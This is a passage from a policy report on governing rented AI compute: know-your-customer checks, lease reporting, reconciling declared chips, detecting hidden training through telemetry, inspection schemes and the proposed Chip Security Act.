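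Other companies' policies show that a provider may know who a customer is and still serve it. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military, but export law did not prohibit the sales. OpenAI did suspend users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 because it suspected them of distilling its models.

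**Disclosure in Malaysia.** Host countries can require information from every data centre on their territory, whoever made its chips. Malaysia has required a permit for exports and transhipments of American AI chips since July 2025, and now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could then compare chip imports with exports and check whether a site's power use fits the chips it reports. They would still need the name and ultimate parent company of each large tenant, but Malaysia may hesitate to ask for these because so much of its data-centre capacity has links to China.

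### Costs, secrecy and evasion

The cost of a KYC rule depends mostly on the threshold at which checks start. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime, but they have millions of customers. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a small number of customers at a few large providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. That expectation is less realistic now that many specialist clouds rent out advanced chips, so exempting small providers would leave a large gap.

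Exempting small rentals makes more sense. A customer at the remote-access rule's threshold pays roughly $16 million a year, so a provider that spent $50,000 investigating the customer's ownership would use only 0.3% of that revenue. The January 2024 proposal would have been much more burdensome because it had no minimum size, although providers could have applied for exemptions.

Confidentiality matters more when officials want to know what a customer is doing. Egan and Heim compare the problem to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple and warn of a backlash if checks intrude on customers' models and data. Their scheme therefore relies on identity, ownership and chip-hours, none of which requires access to code. But even a customer's name can be commercially sensitive. The remote-access rule may make this worse. It requires a data centre to tell its chip supplier about its customers, and the supplier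 also sells to the data centre's competitors. Confidential reports to a government would avoid that problem, though some foreign customers may trust the US government even less than they trust Nvidia.

Customers can use shell companies to get past a careless check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told BIS in response to its 2023 rule that controls on cloud access would depend heavily on how well providers carry out KYC checks, since Chinese customers might disguise themselves. For example, a provider would have had to look past two other companies to find Alibaba behind its contract with Megaspeed.

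Public registers are of limited help. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement to report beneficial owners would make shell companies easier to identify, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers can still ask where a customer's money comes from. A company with no trading history that commits $100 million to a cluster must have a backer. Customers of this size are also few enough for government investigators to look into each one. It is much harder to catch an established business that secretly rents chips for someone else.

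Customers could also move to a cloud with fewer checks. CSET thought that restricting Chinese customers' access would encourage them to use non-U.S. providers and deprive the United States of information about Chinese AI. Egan and Heim addressed a similar concern about KYC by proposing common rules with allies, which the United States could ultimately enforce by withholding chips.

The remote-access rule weakens the objection, because it applies to American-designed chips in any foreign data centre. Moonshot, for instance, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. At the B200's rating, 8,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 288 million, 24 times the threshold. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese companies probably already rent there, but there is much less information about those rentals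 than about rentals in Southeast Asia. Officials would have known more about them if the Commerce Department had finalised its January 2024 proposal.

No single provider knows what a customer rents elsewhere, so Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, though American competition law might restrict this. They note that US authorities have approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats, and ask for similar guidance on compute. Providers could use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

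This works only if both providers record the customer in the same way. If a developer rents from one provider through a Singaporean subsidiary and from another through an Irish one, the names will not match. Providers would have to compare the customers' ultimate parent companies, which requires thorough ownership checks. A government could combine the providers' reports itself, but it would miss contracts with foreign providers that do not report to it.

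### What a lease report should contain

A useful report would let officials identify the customer, add up its rentals and find the same contract in someone else's report.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A contract number that both parties use | Matching the lessor's report with the lessee's, so that officials count the chips once |
| Legal names and registration numbers of the chips' owner, the operator and the lessee | Finding the responsible companies |
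| The lessee's headquarters, ultimate parent and every company in between | Applying export rules and adding up rentals by subsidiaries |
| Individuals who control the lessee or own at least 25% of it | Finding private owners whom a list of parent companies would miss |
| Who pays, and any guarantor | Exposing a backer behind a new or very small company |
| Whether the lessee will use the chips or pass them on, and to whom | Following the chain to the final user |
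| Address of each site, and any network links between sites | Locating the chips and applying thresholds across linked sites |
| Type and number of chips, and their aggregate TPP | Measuring capacity |
| Start and end dates, notice period, and whether the capacity is reserved or on demand | Counting capacity on a given date |
| Chip-hours used and the peak number of chips in each quarter | Estimating computation and catching short bursts of use |
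| Declared use, and the expected FLOP of any large training run | Comparing the contract with the developer's duties under AI laws |
| Documents that the lessor checked, and when | Showing whether the lessor verified the answers or only collected them |

The lessor could fill in most of these fields from its contract, its billing system and a proper ownership check. The lessee would have to supply the declared use, the expected FLOP and the names of any further users. Both should file reports, because a dishonest intermediary could leave the final user out of its own.

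Suppliers often find a customer before they install the chips, so the parties to a large lease could file the first report before delivery, when a government can still stop the shipment. They would then update it each quarter and whenever the ownership or the final user changed. If the threshold were 758 H100-equivalents across a customer and all its affiliates, the requirement would cover INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia and Tencent's near Osaka, but not a student renting a server for an afternoon.

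## Can anyone check that all rented capacity has been declared?

Nobody can currently check that all rented capacity has been declared. Companies already keep records that would let an authority check most large leases, but the authority could still miss a lease that both parties left out of their reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared computing was what the company claimed from looking for undeclared computing. A cloud provider can do part of the first task with data from its own machines, but the second requires records from many companies and often help from other governments.

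### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

A provider's billing records already give an upper limit on what a customer could have computed. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer renting many chips with very fast links between them is much more likely to be planning large-scale training.

Power and memory readings help distinguish training from inference because training involves extra steps. In both, the model processes text and produces an output (the forward pass). Training then runs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

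Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, including 421 in which they disguised training as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a probe clamped around a chip's power cables to measure the current millions of times a second.

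| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at a time | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% for training against everything else | 97% for training, inference and non-AI work, without disguises |
| Errors | 3.06% of other work flagged as training, 1.1% of training missed | Not split in the same way |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% of training detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

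These error rates are low, but if few customers lie, most of a provider's alarms would still be false. Suppose 1,000 customers say they are not training models and ten of them are lying. A single test with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would, on average, catch all ten and also flag about 30 honest customers. Repeating the test over several days would remove random errors, but it would still flag an honest customer whose unusual software looks like training every time.

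Disguising training is also expensive for the customer. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69%, so the customer would have to rent about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which the provider would record on the bill. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, the case most relevant to large models. But eight chips are far fewer than a frontier cluster contains, and neither pair claims to have tried every disguise.

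Correctly recognising inference may not rule out training, because a model uses inference to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. A classifier also cannot tell which model a customer is training, or whether the customer is continuing a run that began with another provider. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists splitting work across accounts and providers as one way to defeat classification.

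### What encryption and whole-cluster leases take away

On an ordinary cloud, the provider controls the system that collects the readings, and the customer controls only its own programs. A customer that rents a whole cluster may control all the software, and could then send the provider fake readings or replay readings from an earlier, permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that situation, including a secure way to read the chip's sensors and sign the results.

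An external power probe avoids this problem because the lessee's software cannot alter its readings. The lessor often owns the machines, so it may be able to install probes, but someone would have to protect them from tampering throughout the lease. At one probe per chip, a large site would need tens of thousands.

Encryption also limits what an inspector can learn from network traffic. Baker and colleagues describe "network taps", devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that an inspector can compare it with the declared work. If the lessee encrypts that traffic and keeps the key, the inspector can see how much data moved and when, but not what it was.

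A related technology, Confidential Computing, hides a customer's data from the cloud provider while the chip is processing it. It could also help with verification, because the chip can sign a certificate showing which program it ran. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers can break current versions, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

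An inspector could also rerun random parts of a declared training job on trusted machines and check whether the results match the lessee's records. This would test the lessee's account much more closely than a power reading can. But the inspector would need the lessee's code and data, a secure cluster to run them on, and ways to detect records designed to pass the test.

### When the lessor reports 40,000 chips and its customers report 32,000

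An authority can find undeclared leases by requiring both lessors and customers to report their leases and then comparing the reports. Suppose a lessor reports leasing out 40,000 H100s, but its customers' reports add up to only 32,000. The 8,000-chip difference has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Innocent or suspicious? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides counted on different dates | Innocent | Start and end dates of the contracts |
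| Some customers are too small to report | Innocent | The lessor's total for customers below the threshold |
| A customer reported to another government | Innocent | A request to that government |
| A customer left out chips that it subleased | Innocent if the subtenant reported them | The subtenant's report |
| One side counted chips that are not yet installed | Innocent | Delivery records and an inspection |
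| A customer hid a cluster from the authority | Suspicious | Invoices, payments and access logs |
| A shell company signed the lease and never reported | Suspicious | Ownership checks and the source of its money |
| The lessor invented a lease to reduce its own total | Suspicious | Proof that a customer paid for and used the chips |

Suppose small customers account for 3,500 of the missing chips, different dates for 2,000 and a customer abroad for 1,500. That leaves 1,000 unexplained, or 2.5% of the lessor's figure. Even 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold in the US remote-access rule and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

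The authority has to match individual contracts as well as totals. If one customer hid 5,000 chips and two others both reported a different set of 5,000, the totals would still agree.

Matching finds nothing if neither the lessor nor the lessee declares the lease. The authority then has to compare the declared chips with other evidence of how many exist. Suppose a country had no AI chips in 2024 and has since imported 110,000 H100s, exported 4,000 and confirmed the destruction of 1,000. It should have 105,000, so if owners declare only 100,000, the other 5,000 need an explanation. Sales records from chipmakers and server companies can fill gaps in the customs data, but not for smuggled chips that the sellers recorded as going elsewhere.

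Power data are less precise. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 100,000 H100s would draw about 116 megawatts, so a 5% error in the estimate could hide the whole shortfall. Power data are better for finding a large undeclared site than for counting the chips at a known one.

A chip count can balance even when an owner is hiding a rental. If an owner declares 8,000 chips, says it uses them itself and secretly rents them to somebody else, the imports, inventory and power use will all match its report. An auditor might still find the rental income in the owner's accounts. At SemiAnalysis' price of $2.35 per chip per hour, the chips would earn about $165 million a year. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as only a supplement because companies can forge documents, but forgery is harder when employees can safely report it.

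Congress has considered paying such employees. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The House still had to approve it. The bill covers illegal chip exports, so it would not reward someone for reporting a lawful lease that a company had not declared.

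### International agreements that depend on a complete count

An international limit on training would need stronger checks, because a government might help its own companies to cheat. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether their snapshots match it. In simplified form, the number of chips to inspect is:

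**inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)**

Here p is the desired probability of catching a forbidden run, and q is the share of the fleet's chips that hold evidence of it. Suppose a lessor has 100,000 H100s, and someone uses some of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations over 30 days. At peak speed, that takes about 3,860 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,860 will hold a snapshot from the run, so q is 3.7%. Inspecting 62 random chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence.

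Shavit worries that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. A lessee could do the same without any of the owners knowing, by renting a tenth of the run's chips from each of ten such lessors. Inspecting 62 chips at only one lessor would then give about a 20% chance of catching the run. Inspecting 62 at each of the ten would restore the chance to 90%, if one authority combined the results.

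The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Shavit's scheme places the duties on the chip owner and generally assumes that the owner is also training the model. When the chips are rented out, the owner has the chips and the snapshots but the renter has the training record, so the owner would need a contract that obliges the renter to hand it over. Many existing chips also lack the necessary security features, and the scheme has no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

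Baker and colleagues deal with leases more directly. Companies that own large clusters would declare them, and companies that use large clusters would declare what they did with them, so a cloud provider and its customer would each have to make a declaration. The proposal covers work that takes thousands of chips several months. If a violation were discovered, the authority would consider whether the provider had reported its customer. Failure to report could suggest that the provider was complicit, but it could also mean that the customer had deceived the provider. Baker and colleagues also want commitments from every country that hosts a lot of compute, since a country outside the agreement could rent chips to a company inside it.

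The strictest of the three proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. That threshold is about a forty-seventh of the one in the US remote-access rule. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation.

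Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, including their locations and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Chips could remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The register would not have to name renters, because Scher and colleagues rely on continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing, whoever is using them. Companies from countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries under this monitoring, although members could ban such rentals. If the monitoring works, the renter's identity matters less than it does for US export controls.

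Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more almost immediately, clusters of 100 in about 100 days and clusters of 16 only by the second year. Satellites help mainly with large sites, so governments would depend on sales records, inspections and informants to find small ones. These estimates are judgements rather than test results. The institute also accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

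Authorities could also collect data from the hardware itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that chip custodians report their computation totals to national agencies and an international one, and that the hardware later send reports directly to the international agency too. Direct reports would make it harder for a custodian to understate the total, but authorities would still have to link the reported computation to the lessee who used it.

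The 2026 experiments strengthen the monitoring part of these proposals. Earlier work had mostly shown that classifiers could recognise training when nobody was hiding it. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises and concluded that the main remaining problem is hardware security, which means making sure the readings are genuine. Their work does little to help find chips that nobody is monitoring.

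### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

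The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes this as mandatory location verification, but ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch. The department could accept other methods, including periodic audits at the approved destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that an owner could move incriminating items off-site before a periodic audit. Random or short-notice inspections would be harder to evade.

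Remote location checks would be faster. A trusted computer could send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

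Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting the chips. Suppose a Malaysian company rents 2,000 chips in Johor until June, and a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary takes over the lease in July. The chips stay in the same racks, so every location check would return the same result as before. Login records might show that the new users connect from Singapore, but they could be in Shenzhen, relaying commands through a computer in Singapore.

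Location checks could still help with reconciliation by confirming that leased chips are at the site named in the contract and that an owner has not declared the same chips at two sites. ZDNet Korea also reports that the Commerce Department would have to write rules on reporting unapproved changes of end user. If the department treated a new remote tenant as a new end user, the resulting reports could reveal more about leases than the location checks would.

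### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it could reveal about rentals | Readiness | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most that a customer could have computed | Ready | Lessor |
| Matching both sides' reports | Leases that one side left out | Needs a reporting duty, but no new technology | Lessor, lessee and sometimes a foreign government |
| Inventories and random inspections | Missing or undeclared chips | Ready for known sites | Host government |
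| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Ready | None |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden tenants and false reports | Quick to set up, but of uncertain reliability | Employees, and governments willing to protect them |
| Workload classification on an ordinary cloud | Undeclared training | Advanced prototype | Lessor |
| External power probes | Undeclared training on whole-cluster leases | Early prototype | Site owner, with regular inspections |
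| Remote location checks | Whether chips are where the lessor says | Apparently feasible, but not yet required | Chipmaker and chip owner |
| Network taps and certificates from chips | Which programs and data a lessee used | Research problems remain | Chipmakers, lessees and rival governments |

The last group will take the longest. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip security features able to resist skilled governments would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Retrofitting existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, an agreement between rivals would need on-site inspectors or have to keep some chips switched off.

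A single government could begin matching reports much sooner for leases where it has authority over both companies. If an American company rents a cluster in Malaysia to a Chinese company, the United States could compel the American company to report but might get nothing from the Chinese one. Malaysia could inspect the building, and China could examine the Chinese company's accounts, but neither has to share its findings with the United States.
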